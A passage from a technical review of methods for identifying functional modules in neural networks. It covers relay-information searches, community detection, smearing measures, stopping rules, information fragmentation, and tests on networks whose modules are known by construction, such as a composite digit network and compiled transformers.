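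Mele and colleagues tested the method on "student" networks that imitate a smaller "teacher" network. The student has several neurons for each teacher neuron, so a good selection should include at least one from each of these groups. They checked every subset when the teacher had two hidden neurons and the student had ten. When the teacher had five and the student had 25, they used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse set to avoid getting stuck.

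When the student's neurons were exact copies of the teacher's, the method picked one neuron from each group, giving the minimal sets of two and five. This is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the teacher neurons' signs in this test are independent and equally often positive and negative, so all the patterns are equally probable. With unlimited data, every subset would have zero mapping entropy. The method picked the correct sets only because the patterns' frequencies in a finite sample are never exactly equal.

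The minimal sets were also fragile. When the student's weights differed slightly from the teacher's, the best pair in the smaller network came from a single group. In trained students, the selection needed four neurons instead of two, or 15 instead of five, to represent the groups evenly. Mele and colleagues interpret the extra neurons as a measure of how much the student's neurons still vary around their teacher's. A search for modules can therefore select three times as many neurons as the function requires.

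A second experiment shows that we can't assume the best sets in a trained network are nested. The network had 30 hidden neurons and learned to separate two kinds of synthetic signal. Half the neurons became localised, with large weights on only a few inputs, and the other half became oscillatory, with weights that alternate in sign across the input. Either half was enough to separate the signals.

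After 1,000 passes through the training data, the best very small sets consisted almost entirely of localised neurons, while the best sets of ten or more consisted almost entirely of oscillatory ones. A search that started from the best set of 15 and removed one neuron at a time would be left with oscillatory neurons and miss the best small sets. Greedy removal could fail in the same way in the digit network, but this result doesn't show that it does, because mapping entropy differs from relay information.

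Mele and colleagues also disabled the neurons outside the selected set and measured accuracy. The network was generally more accurate with the selected set than with a random set of the same size, both on the synthetic signals and on randomly shifted MNIST images of 1s and 7s. The advantage was clearest for small sets, and on the synthetic task it had almost disappeared when 22 of the 30 neurons were kept. Random sets are a weak comparison, though, and without labels the method can't show which neurons serve which digit.

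### Dividing the whole network into communities

Community detection divides all the neurons into groups at once. It treats the network as a graph in which the strength of each link is the similarity between two neurons' activity, measured for example by correlation or mutual information. It then looks for the partition with the highest modularity $Q$, the same formula that measures structural modularity when the links are weights. Building the graph only requires estimating the similarity of each pair of neurons (190 pairs for 20 neurons, 499,500 for 1,000), which takes far less data than estimating the joint patterns of a whole layer.

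Community detection groups neurons that hold the same information, whereas the neurons in a relay set may hold different parts of the information needed to produce the output. In the four-class network, neurons 1 and 4 both hold $A$, so they are perfectly correlated and form one community. Neuron 2 is uncorrelated with either, but neurons 1 and 2 together identify the class, and the plain version of greedy removal counts them as one module. A graph built from pairs of neurons also can't show information that requires three or more neurons.

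Correlation has its own difficulty because it can be positive or negative. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2024) counts positive and negative links separately, so neurons whose activity rises and falls together tend to share a module, while neurons whose activity moves in opposite directions tend to be in different ones. A neuron that turns on for 3s and one that turns off for 3s would therefore be separated, although they carry the same information and mutual information would link them.

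The sign is useful for some tasks. Tanner and colleagues trained a recurrent network to decide which of two noisy stimuli had the higher average. Their method found four modules. Two tracked the evidence for one stimulus or the other, and the other two were related to the period when the network had to wait before answering.

*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) questions whether the random baseline in the formula for $Q$ suits similarities between neurons, because similarities constrain each other in a way that ordinary links don't. If neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do neurons 2 and 3, then neurons 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Part of the apparent clustering may come from this constraint.

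Communities can still match known groups of neurons. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) finds that clusters in graphs of activation patterns are related to the neurons that represent different classes. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trained recurrent networks to reduce the mutual information between two predefined groups of neurons, then applied community detection without revealing the groups. Average agreement was 0.926, where 1 is perfect, with a spread of 0.224, so some runs must have scored well below the average. This was also a favourable test, because training had pushed the two groups apart.

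### A worked case from reinforcement learning

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* uses both the wiring between neurons and their activity to find modules. Its networks control an agent in small grid worlds that must either reach a goal while avoiding obstacles or find the correct one of two keys. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Training penalises large weights, especially between neurons far apart in an artificial layout, which encourages separate modules to form.

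The starting point is the Louvain algorithm, a fast method for finding partitions with high $Q$. It moves neurons between communities as long as $Q$ improves, then treats each community as a single node and repeats. Applied directly to a layered network, it tends to cut modules apart between layers, partly because each input connects to so many neurons. The study therefore adapts the procedure:

1. Run Louvain on the weights without the inputs, then assign each input to the community with which it has the strongest connection.
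2. Do the same for a second graph, in which the links are correlations between the neurons' activations.
3. Score the partition from the weights by adding two numbers. Isolation is the share of a module's total weight that stays inside it, averaged over the modules. Alignment is the agreement with the partition from the correlations, corrected for chance.
4. Merge the two neighbouring modules that raise this sum the most, and repeat until no merger raises it.

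Isolation counts as zero if there is only one module, which discourages merging everything. The merging is greedy, so, like neuron removal, it can't undo an early mistake. Compared with ordinary Louvain, the merging procedure increased isolation by 16.8% and alignment by 33.7%. Setting the inputs aside at the start increased isolation by another 2.4% but lowered alignment by 1.6%.

The resulting modules mostly corresponded to directions of movement. To check this, the researchers set all the parameters of one module to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one three-dimensional network, disabling a module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a network for the key task, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters did more harm than disabling it. In the three-dimensional network, reversing the signs lowered the agent's success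 rate by 73% on average, compared with 36% for disabling, because the agent actively moved the wrong way.

These interventions are better evidence of function than the partition alone, and they also show where the method is less reliable. In a key-task network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. The correlation graph divides less clearly in such networks, and alignment is a less reliable sign of modularity there, according to the study.

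By the time modules emerged, the separation had also lowered success rates by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the key task. An ordinary digit network has no penalty of this kind, and its functions may share many neurons. Community detection of this type can't represent that overlap because it puts every neuron in exactly one module. Greedy removal can represent it because it produces a separate ranking for each digit.

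## From a ranking of neurons to module size and membership

The greedy search returns the order in which it removes neurons. A five-neuron module would be the last five in that order, but the search doesn't determine whether the module has five neurons, four or twelve. Hintze and Adami don't specify how much information a set may lose and still count as a module. They give every neuron a score for every digit instead of separating members from non-members.

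### Scores for single neurons

The simplest score is the information lost when the search removes the neuron. If $Y_R$ is the set that remains after the removal of neuron $n$, the loss is

$$\Delta I(n)=I_R(Y_R\cup n)-I_R(Y_R)$$

This score fails when neurons hold information jointly. Under the plain version of the search, which ignores the remainder, removing the first neuron of an XOR pair loses the whole bit, so the second has nothing left to lose and scores 0, although the network needs both. Hintze and Adami therefore use a running sum, the aggregated relay information:

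$$I_A(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta I(i)$$

The neurons are numbered in order of removal. Both XOR neurons now score 1 bit.

Most terms in this sum cancel, so $I_A(n)$ is the information in the whole layer minus the information left after removing neuron $n$. No neurons remain after the last removal, so the last neuron always scores the layer's full information, even if it contributes little itself.

In the four-class network, the search removes the constant neuron 3 first, which loses no information, so neuron 3 scores 0. Neurons 1 and 2 then tie. If the search removes neuron 1 next, neuron 1 scores 1 bit and neuron 2 scores 2 bits, although each contributes exactly 1 bit. Removing neuron 2 before neuron 1 would swap their scores.

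Hintze and Adami also calculate essentiality, the information lost by removing only one neuron from the set. The table compares the three scores, in bits, under the plain version, with essentiality measured from the full layer.

| Network | Neuron, in order of removal | Loss at removal | Running sum | Essentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes | 3 (constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 1 (holds $A$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
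| | 2 (holds $B$) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| XOR pair | first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | second | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two exact copies | first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | second | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Essentiality doesn't depend on the order of removal, and it gives sensible values for the first two networks. But it gives both copies a score of 0, even though the network needs at least one of them. Hintze and Adami acknowledge this weakness, and they also define essentiality both from the full set of neurons and from the minimal set. The minimal set contains only one copy, and removing it loses 1 bit.

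These scores behave differently under the relay version, which conditions on the remainder. For a network that is always right, essentiality measured from the full layer is then

$$H(X_{in})-H(X_{in}\mid Y_n)=I(X_{in};Y_n)$$

This is the neuron's individual information about the class. Each copy then has an essentiality of 1 bit and each XOR neuron has 0, whereas Hintze and Adami expect a redundant neuron's essentiality to be 0. The running sum also fails for the XOR pair, because it gives the first neuron 0 and the second 1 bit. Both measures work as Hintze and Adami intend only under the plain version.

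### The functional association matrix

Repeating the search for every class gives each neuron one score per class. Sardar and colleagues arrange these scores in a functional association matrix, with a row for each class and a column for each hidden neuron. The digit network's matrix has 10 rows and 20 columns. If every digit had its own neurons, each column would have at most one high value.

Sardar and colleagues fill the matrix with aggregated relay information, but in one figure caption they describe this quantity as the loss at a neuron's own removal. These two quantities can give quite different matrices, as the table above shows. Aggregated relay information is a running sum, so every row contains at least one neuron with the full score, and a high value isn't by itself evidence of a module.

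They use the matrix to calculate smearing, the degree to which the same neurons serve several functions. The formula comes from *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence* (Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami, 2018). The networks in that study evolved to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The study's matrix showed how much information each of ten hidden neurons had about a block's size, location and direction, beyond what the sensors showed.

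The overlap between two functions in one neuron is the smaller of the two amounts of information. For example, a neuron with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.5 about location and 0.3 about size has overlaps of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 bits, for a total of 0.7. Adding up these totals for all neurons gives

$$S_N=\sum_i\sum_{j>k}\min(M_{ji},M_{ki})$$

where $M_{ji}$ is the entry for function $j$ and neuron $i$. A companion formula compares pairs of neurons within each function:

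$$S_C=\sum_i\sum_{j>k}\min(M_{ij},M_{ik})$$

Here $i$ is the function, and $j$ and $k$ are neurons. The paper swaps the labels $S_N$ and $S_C$ between its prose and its equations, so a reported value is ambiguous without its formula.

Suppose a layer of three neurons has these scores, in bits:

| Function | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a 3? | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Is it an 8? | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

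The smaller values in the three columns are 0.05, 0.10 and 0, so $S_N$ is 0.15 bits. For $S_C$, the three pairs in the top row contribute 0.10, 0 and 0, and those in the bottom row contribute 0.05, 0.05 and 0.20, for a total of 0.40 bits. Only $S_N$ measures overlap between functions. Two neurons that serve only one digit, the same for both, have an $S_N$ of zero, but their $S_C$ is positive because the module has more than one member.

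Smearing also depends on the order in which neurons are removed, because the running sum does. In the four-class network, the search for any single class assigns 0 bits to neuron 3, 0.5 bits to whichever of neurons 1 and 2 it removes first, and 0.81 bits to the other. For the same network, $S_N$ is 7.87 bits if the search removes neuron 1 first for all four classes, but 6.62 bits if it removes neuron 1 first for two classes and neuron 2 first for the other two.

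$S_N$ also depends on the width of the layer. If every neuron has 0.1 bits of information about each of two digits, $S_N$ is 1 bit for a layer of 10 neurons and 2 bits for a layer of 20. Sardar and colleagues measured smearing in layers of 10 to 30 neurons and found that it fell as the layers widened, but they warn that the values may not be comparable across widths. Dividing by the number of neurons wouldn't fix this, because adding ten constant neurons to a layer of ten would halve the average without separating any functions.

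The 2018 comparison avoided this difficulty because every network had ten hidden neurons. Hintze and colleagues found the least smearing in Markov Brains, which are networks of logic gates, and the most in ordinary recurrent networks.

### Where to stop

A researcher needs a stopping rule to turn a ranking into a module. The table uses an invented layer of ten neurons and the question "is it a 3 or not". It shows how much information remains as the search removes neurons, and how much the next removal will lose.

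| Neurons left | Information (bits) | Cost of next removal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One option is to keep the smallest set that holds a fixed share of the total. For a 90% share, the set must hold at least 0.423 bits, which gives a module of five neurons. This is equivalent to applying a cut-off to a row of the functional association matrix, because the five members are exactly the neurons whose aggregated relay information exceeds 10% of the total. The rule is easy to apply, but the share is arbitrary. A 95% share gives six neurons and an 80% share gives four.

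Another option is to stop removing neurons just before the largest drop in information. That drop, 0.14 bits, comes when the set shrinks from three neurons to two, so the module has three. This rule needs no threshold, but it is sensitive to small errors. If the estimate for two neurons were 0.25 bits instead of 0.21, the largest drop would come one step later and the module would have two neurons. Hintze and Adami look for a bend in a curve only to choose the number of clusters in their activation data.

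A researcher can also compare the information lost at each removal with the losses obtained from shuffled labels, which are pure noise. Suppose that no removal loses more than 0.005 bits with shuffled labels. If the researcher stops before the first removal that loses more than this with the real labels, the module has eight neurons. The rule should compare the losses from individual removals, not the total information in the remaining neurons. The last neuron's 0.10 bits would probably be far above the shuffled total, so a rule that required only a total above the shuffled level would accept a module of one neuron.

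The same curve therefore gives modules of eight, five or three neurons, depending on the rule. Under the shuffled-label rule, module size also depends on the amount of data. More images reduce the noise, so smaller contributions pass the test and the module can grow even though the network hasn't changed.

### Stopping rules in feature selection

Researchers have compared stopping rules in practice for feature selection, the task of choosing inputs for a classifier. Their searches usually grow a set of inputs instead of shrinking it.

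Stopping when the information reaches its maximum doesn't work well. Adding an input can't reduce the true information, so the full set always reaches the maximum, but estimates can fall as inputs are added. François, Rossi and colleagues tested this in *Resampling methods for parameter-free and robust feature selection with mutual information* (2007), using an artificial problem with ten inputs, only five of which mattered. The set with the highest estimate was the right five at only three settings of the estimator. *Advances in Feature Selection with Mutual Information* (2009) reports that stopping at the maximum mostly selected two or three features.

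François and colleagues instead shuffle the candidate input's values among the examples. This preserves the input's distribution but breaks its connection to the target. The search continues only if the real input adds significantly more information than the shuffled copies. A module search could shuffle a single neuron's states in the same way. The other neurons would keep their information about the digit, so the comparison would be closer to the real case than one with shuffled labels.

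Yu and Príncipe (2018), in *Simple stopping criteria for information theoretic feature selection*, compared four rules for when to stop selecting features on ten datasets. One rule stopped when the unused features could add no more than 0.0001 to the information. Two used shuffled features, and the fourth used a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether an apparent relationship could be due to chance. Yu and Príncipe judged each rule by how close the number of features it selected was to the number that gave the best classification accuracy.

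The waveform dataset has 21 features, and the best number to keep was 11. The threshold rule chose 11, the two shuffling rules chose 4 and 5, and the chi-squared rule chose 3. The threshold rule had the best average rank, but it was unreliable. It kept every feature on two other datasets, where about half were enough, and changing one setting of the entropy estimator raised its choice on waveform from 11 features to 17.

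These results suggest that a module's reported size depends on both the stopping rule and the estimator. Classification accuracy provides an independent check on feature selection, but a module can be checked independently only if its members are known in advance or a researcher tests it by knockout.

### Information fragmentation

It is also possible to fix the amount of information first and look for the smallest set that holds it. Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022), in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks*, call the size of this set the fragmentation of the information. For a feature $Z$, such as whether the image shows a 3, it is

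$$F_\theta=\min\{|S| : I(S;Z)\ge\theta H(Z)\}$$

where $S$ is any set of neurons, $|S|$ is its size, and $\theta$ is the share of the feature's entropy that the set has to provide. If no set provides enough, the fragmentation is recorded as −1.

This resembles the fixed-share rule, but the share is a fraction of the feature's entropy, not of the information in the layer. The search also differs, because it tries every set of one neuron, then every set of two, and so on until it finds one that qualifies. In the invented layer, the total of 0.47 bits is nearly all the entropy of the question. The greedy search found a set of five neurons with 90% of it, so $F_{0.9}$ is at most 5. It would be lower if greedy removal had missed a qualifying set of four.

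Starting with small sets saves time only if the fragmentation is low. A layer of 20 neurons has 1,350 sets of up to three neurons, but 616,665 sets of up to ten.

Fragmentation handles synergy well because it never scores the neurons of a set separately. Bohm and colleagues evolved Markov Brains with eight memory neurons to repeat a stream of bits after delays of one to eight steps. In one network, two memory neurons held an output bit as their XOR, so the bit had a fragmentation of 2. In another, one output required three neurons, while in the simplest networks every output required only one. All of these networks performed the task perfectly, so a function's module size can't be inferred from the task alone.

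Changing $\theta$ can replace the module entirely. In the earlier example with three neurons, $A$ and $B$ are independent bits, the question is whether both are 1, and $C$ gives the answer with some errors. The smallest set is $\{A,B\}$ when $\theta=1$ but $\{C\}$ when $\theta=0.5$. Greedy removal can't produce both sets, because the sets it produces are always nested.

There may also be more than one answer for the same $\theta$. Bohm and colleagues define a distinct informative set as one that holds enough information and contains no smaller set that does. In the four-class network with neuron 4 (the copy of neuron 1), both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ are distinct informative sets for the full class, but greedy removal returns only one of them.

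Listing both sets shows the ambiguity but not which set the network uses. Bohm and colleagues rule out some sets by checking whether the wiring allows them to influence the feature. This works for sparsely connected Markov Brains but is less useful for the digit network, where every hidden neuron connects to every output.

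## Tests on networks whose modules are known

Nobody knows in advance which neurons form a module in an ordinary trained network, so an error in the search would go undetected. Hintze and Adami therefore also tested their method on a composite network they assembled from parts with known functions.

### How the composite network is built

Hintze and Adami started with ten small networks, one per digit. Each has 784 inputs, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, and learns to tell its own digit from the other nine. They trained these detectors separately until each reached 98% accuracy. This took considerably longer than training the full network, the comparison network of the same size that learns all ten digits at once. The full network reached 96% after 43 passes through the training data.

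They then combined the ten pairs of hidden neurons into one layer of 20. Every hidden neuron keeps its 784 weights from the image and its weight to the output neuron of its own detector. The other 180 of the 200 weights between the hidden and output layers are zero, and they did not train the assembled network further. Each digit has a module of exactly two neurons. As in the full network, the answer is the digit whose output neuron is the most active.

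An accuracy of 98% is less impressive for a yes/no question than for a choice among ten digits, because a detector of 3s that always answered no would be right for 90% of images. If half of a 98%-accurate detector's errors are missed 3s and half are false alarms, it misses one 3 in ten, and its answers provide only 0.34 of the 0.47 bits needed to determine whether each image is a 3. Hintze and Adami give the accuracy of each detector but not of the assembled network.

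### What the search recovered

Hintze and Adami ran the greedy search for each digit and plotted the aggregated relay information (the running sum of the losses) and essentiality of all 20 neurons. In both plots, the two neurons of each detector stand out for their own digit. Both are highly essential, which suggests that each detector uses both of its neurons.

The one false positive is neuron 16, which has high aggregated relay information about the digit 1, although Hintze and Adami find it entirely redundant and non-essential for that digit. If the pairs are in the order of the digits, this neuron belongs to the detector of 8s or, if the numbering starts at 1 instead of 0, to the detector of 7s. The running sum can produce such an error when another neuron holds the same information. Measuring essentiality revealed the error here, but it would be a poor filter in general because it also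 misses genuine members whose information is duplicated in other neurons.

The result is good, but Hintze and Adami present it only in two plots. They don't report how often the search assigned neurons correctly. They also don't apply a stopping rule to see whether it gives modules of two neurons, and a reader who already knows that the modules are pairs can easily see pairs in the plots. Both plots show the same composite network. Hintze and Adami say only that training other networks had "marginally different outcomes".

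Twenty neurons form 190 possible pairs, so a random guess has a 1 in 190 chance of finding the right pair for a given digit and a 19% chance of finding exactly one of its two neurons. Finding all ten pairs by chance is practically impossible, so even a rough reading of the plots is strong evidence that the scores reflect how the network was built. However, one network is not enough to estimate how often stray neurons occur.

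### How to score recovery

A recovery rate requires a rule for partly correct answers. Let $M$ be the true module and $R$ the set that the method reports. Three common measures are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M|},\qquad \text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap R|}{|M\cup R|}$$

Precision is the share of reported neurons that belong to the module, and recall is the share of the module that the method found. Overlap falls with either kind of error. For a true module of two neurons in a layer of 20:

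| Reported set | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct pair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The correct pair and one stray neuron | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| One correct neuron | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One correct and one wrong neuron | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All 20 neurons | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Taking the two highest-ranked neurons for every digit gives the method the correct module size, so it would test only the ranking. Letting a stopping rule choose the size also tests the rule.

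Other measures score the ranking directly. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen member ranks above a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true members. If the two members rank first and third among 20 neurons, the AUROC is 0.97 and the average precision is 0.83. When members are rare, a few non-members near the top lower the average precision much more than the AUROC.

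The ten digits of one network aren't ten independent tests, because their detectors all feed the same comparison. Estimating a recovery rate would require many separately trained composite networks.

### Are the known modules correct?

Two neurons form the correct module for each detector's own output, but the search measures information about the network's final answer, which depends on all ten outputs. Suppose an image of a 5 gives an output of 0.6 from the detector of 3s and 0.8 from the detector of 5s. The network correctly answers 5. If a researcher disables the two neurons that detect 5s, that detector's output drops to about 0 and the answer becomes 3. Whether the network answers 3 can therefore depend on neurons in any detector.

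The modules would share information even if every detector were perfect. Each image shows exactly one digit, so if none of the other nine detectors fires, the image must be a 3. The pair that detects 3s and the other 18 neurons would therefore hold the same information about whether the image is a 3. Under the relay version of the score, which conditions on the remainder, the correct pair would score zero. Under the plain version, which ignores the remainder, the first removals would tie, and a search that removed one of the pair's neurons first could end up with the other 18 neurons as the module.

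Real detectors make mistakes, which helps the search. Suppose the detectors have the 98% accuracy described above and their errors are independent. Knowing whether any of the other nine fires then gives about 0.22 bits about "is it a 3 or not", compared with 0.34 bits from the detector of 3s. The detector of 3s is still the better source, but by less than the wiring suggests.

Hintze and Adami warn that neurons trained to recognise similar digits, such as 1s and 7s, may correlate. If a neuron in the detector of 7s also responds to many 1s, it carries information about 1s, and a method that detects this is not making an estimation error. The stray neuron could be an example if it belongs to the detector of 7s. Because information outside the correct pair is not always a mistake, a fair test would measure how far the correct pair exceeds the rest.

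### Redundant, complementary and replaceable parts

The composite network is also an easy test because its modules are all the same size and share no neurons. The researchers who introduced the harder systems below did not use them to test relay information. They used lesions, weights, accuracy or correlations, but these systems could also be used to evaluate an information measure.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a system of 24 components that reads 12 random numbers and gives a yes/no answer. Shuffled labels hide each component's role from the program that has to discover it.

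| Role | Number | What happens when components fail |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | Each failure has a large effect |
| Redundant | 3 pairs | Little happens until both members fail |
| Complementary | 3 pairs | Either failure ends the pair's contribution |
| Replaceable | 2 pairs | The failure matters, but a standby copy can take over |
| Peripheral | 3 | The effect is weak |
| Neutral | 2 | There is no effect |

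Tomaszewski measures the effect $C$ of a failure as the average squared change in the output probability, divided by the normal variance of that probability. The interaction between components $i$ and $j$ is

$$J(i,j)=C(\{i,j\})-C(\{i\})-C(\{j\})$$

If disabling either member of a redundant pair alone has no effect and disabling both has an effect of 0.2, $J$ is 0.2. For a complementary pair, disabling either member alone has the same effect as disabling both, so if that effect is 0.2, $J$ is −0.2.

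The program disabled every component once, tried 56 of the 276 possible pairs and made 8 substitutions. It learned from these results to predict the effects of interventions it hadn't tried. Tomaszewski repeated the test on 20 systems, each time withholding at least one redundant, one complementary and one replaceable pair from the program.

The program ranked the critical components perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Rankings based on weight size, gradients or single lesions also scored 1.000, so this test is too easy to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

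The test on redundant pairs was more informative. The program's average precision was 0.541, compared with 0.011 for a rule that adds the effects of two single lesions. This rule predicts zero interaction for every pair, so it can't rank them, and its score is the share of pairs that are redundant (3 of 276). For replaceable components, the program scored 0.746 and the additive rule 0.064.

The program failed on complementary pairs. Its average precision was 0.016, not significantly better than the additive rule's. It got the sign of the interaction right for only 18% of these pairs, compared with 97% of redundant pairs.

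Averages over all pairs would have hidden most of this. Few pairs interact, so the additive rule had the lowest prediction error overall, 0.004 against the program's 0.027. On the interacting pairs that Tomaszewski had deliberately withheld, the additive rule's error rose to 0.054, about twice the program's 0.028. A test of relay information should likewise give separate results for redundant and synergistic modules. The relay version misses exact copies, so a good average could hide complete failure on redundant modules.

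### A network that learns four separate functions

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) fixed the task and let training determine the modules, whereas Tomaszewski fixed the roles by design. Their network has four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each output is a different nonlinear function of one input, so the natural solution is four separate channels.

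Qian and colleagues count modules from the weights, without measuring information:

1. For each neuron in a layer, take the absolute values of its incoming weights and scale them to a common length.
2. Calculate the similarity $S$ of every pair of neurons. It is 1 if both read the same inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they have no inputs in common.
3. Form the matrix $L=I-D^{-1}S$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ contains the row sums of $S$, and calculate its eigenvalues.
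4. Sort the eigenvalues and find the largest gap between neighbours. The number of eigenvalues below the gap is the number of modules.

Suppose two neurons read only input $A$ and two read only input $B$. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so there are two modules. If all four neurons read both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so there is only one module.

The trained network had four modules only under certain conditions. Without noise, or with noise of constant size, it mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them again later. Four clear modules appeared when Qian and colleagues added noise that grew with a neuron's activity. A penalty on the product of squared activations and squared outgoing weights had the same effect:

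$$L_{WA}=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j}W_{\ell,ji}^2\,h_{\ell,i}^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,i}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$, and $W_{\ell,ji}$ is its weight to neuron $j$ in the next layer. An ordinary penalty on squared weights didn't produce modules. Networks with tanh or sigmoid neurons were less modular than those with ReLU neurons, even with the new penalty. This is relevant to the digit network, which uses tanh and has no such penalty.

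A task with four independent parts therefore doesn't guarantee a network with four modules, and a method that finds fewer may be right. The correct number can also differ between layers. In one variant, the functions required a mixture of the second and third inputs. The neurons in the first hidden layer that handled those two inputs had to receive both, so that layer had three modules, while the later layers had four. When the task mixed two of the outputs, the network kept four channels until its last step.

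A researcher could test relay information on this network by searching for the neurons that relay information to each output and comparing them with the groups found from the weights. The outputs are continuous, so they would need binning first. Agreement would be encouraging, but the groups are themselves inferred from the trained weights, so they are a weaker standard than the composite network's construction.

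### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman tested whether a network's wiring can be used as the ground truth for its functional modules. Their network has two modules, each with dense internal connections and its own handwritten digit as input. The network has to return one digit if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for whether the digit is odd or even, so the task strongly favours specialisation.

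To measure a module's specialisation, they test how well its activity predicts each digit, rescale the accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, and subtract the other digit's score from the score for the module's own digit. If a module predicts its own digit with 90% accuracy and the other with 60%, the rescaled scores are 0.89 and 0.56, and its specialisation is 0.33. They also try disabling a module and measuring correlations between its states, but none of these measures is in bits.

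With 25 neurons per module, specialisation was weak even when the structural modularity $Q$ was above 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5. At that level, fewer than about 70 of the 625 possible connections between the modules were present in each direction. In the 2021 version of the study, which used 100 neurons per module and ten repeats, Béna and Goodman report that two of the three measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with less than 1% of the possible connections present.

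Specialisation depended on more than the number of connections. It was weaker when both modules saw both digits or when the two digits were often the same, and stronger when the modules had few neurons. It could also change while the network was processing a single input, falling as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate. A method that measures neurons only at the final step could therefore miss a module that existed earlier.

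One of their designs resembles the composite network, because each module has its own outputs and the module with the highest output decides. Specialisation was lower in this design. Often one module made most of the decisions, so it had to recognise both digits.

This couldn't happen in the composite network, because Hintze and Adami trained the detectors separately. The known modules depend on that training as much as on the zero weights. If someone trained all ten pairs together with the same wiring, the pairs' functions might not be separate. For example, the detector of 3s could respond to some 5s without harm, as long as the detector of 5s responded more strongly.

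Training can also directly encourage groups of neurons to take on separate functions. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) concentrates the activity for each input in a few groups of neurons and encourages different inputs to use different groups. The groups' activity correlates with the input classes, and accuracy stays close to normal. Such networks might be useful intermediate tests between the composite network and an ordinary one.

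### Networks compiled from known programs

A researcher can avoid the uncertainties of training by writing the network's weights directly. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The program determines which attention heads and other components the network uses, as well as the circuit, the connections between components that produce the behaviour.

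Circuit searches have done very well on such networks. The method in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) perfectly recovered circuits of 10 and 15 connections in two compiled transformers, one that calculates the proportion of a given letter and one that reverses a list. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on four compiled tasks. It also explains that this is easier than it sounds, because a compiled transformer performs only one task, so any active attention head is likely to belong to the circuit.

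*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that even in a compiled circuit, the correct set of connections depends on how the researcher disables the others. For example, if a connection always carries the same value, setting it to zero may change the output, while substituting its value from another input changes nothing. Three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly when the search used the same kind of intervention as the definition of the correct circuit, and imperfectly otherwise. An information score would be zero for a constant connection, which matches the result of substitution but might not match the result of setting the value to zero.

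The range of test cases has grown. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes 121 programs generated by GPT-4. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained to follow the circuits of known programs. Their weights are more realistic than those of compiled transformers.

In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) tried to add 30 cases to this benchmark, and 8 passed their check. They trained a second network to recognise circuits in some of the cases and tested it on 16 others. The median AUROC for connections was 0.946, falling to 0.926 when the second network had to judge each connection without information from its neighbours. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to these artificial cases because they know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

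None of these results comes from an information measure. *IBCircuit* (2026) describes a search that could be tested in this way. It looks for a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ that has a lot of information about the network's output $Y$ but little about the full set of components $\mathcal{G}$, by minimising

$$-I(Y;\mathcal{C})+\beta I(\mathcal{G};\mathcal{C})$$

where $\beta$ sets the balance between the two goals. The mutual information in this formula is intractable in practice, so a test on known circuits would also test how well the search approximates it.

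Each InterpBench transformer contains only one circuit, so it can test whether a method finds the working parts but not whether the method assigns them to the right function. Adding more transformers of the same kind would not remove this limitation. The composite network is simple, but it has ten functions that a method must tell apart.

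## Knockout tests and the modules of ordinarily trained networks

An ordinary trained network has no known modules to compare a result with, so the main check on a candidate module is a knockout.

### Information without use

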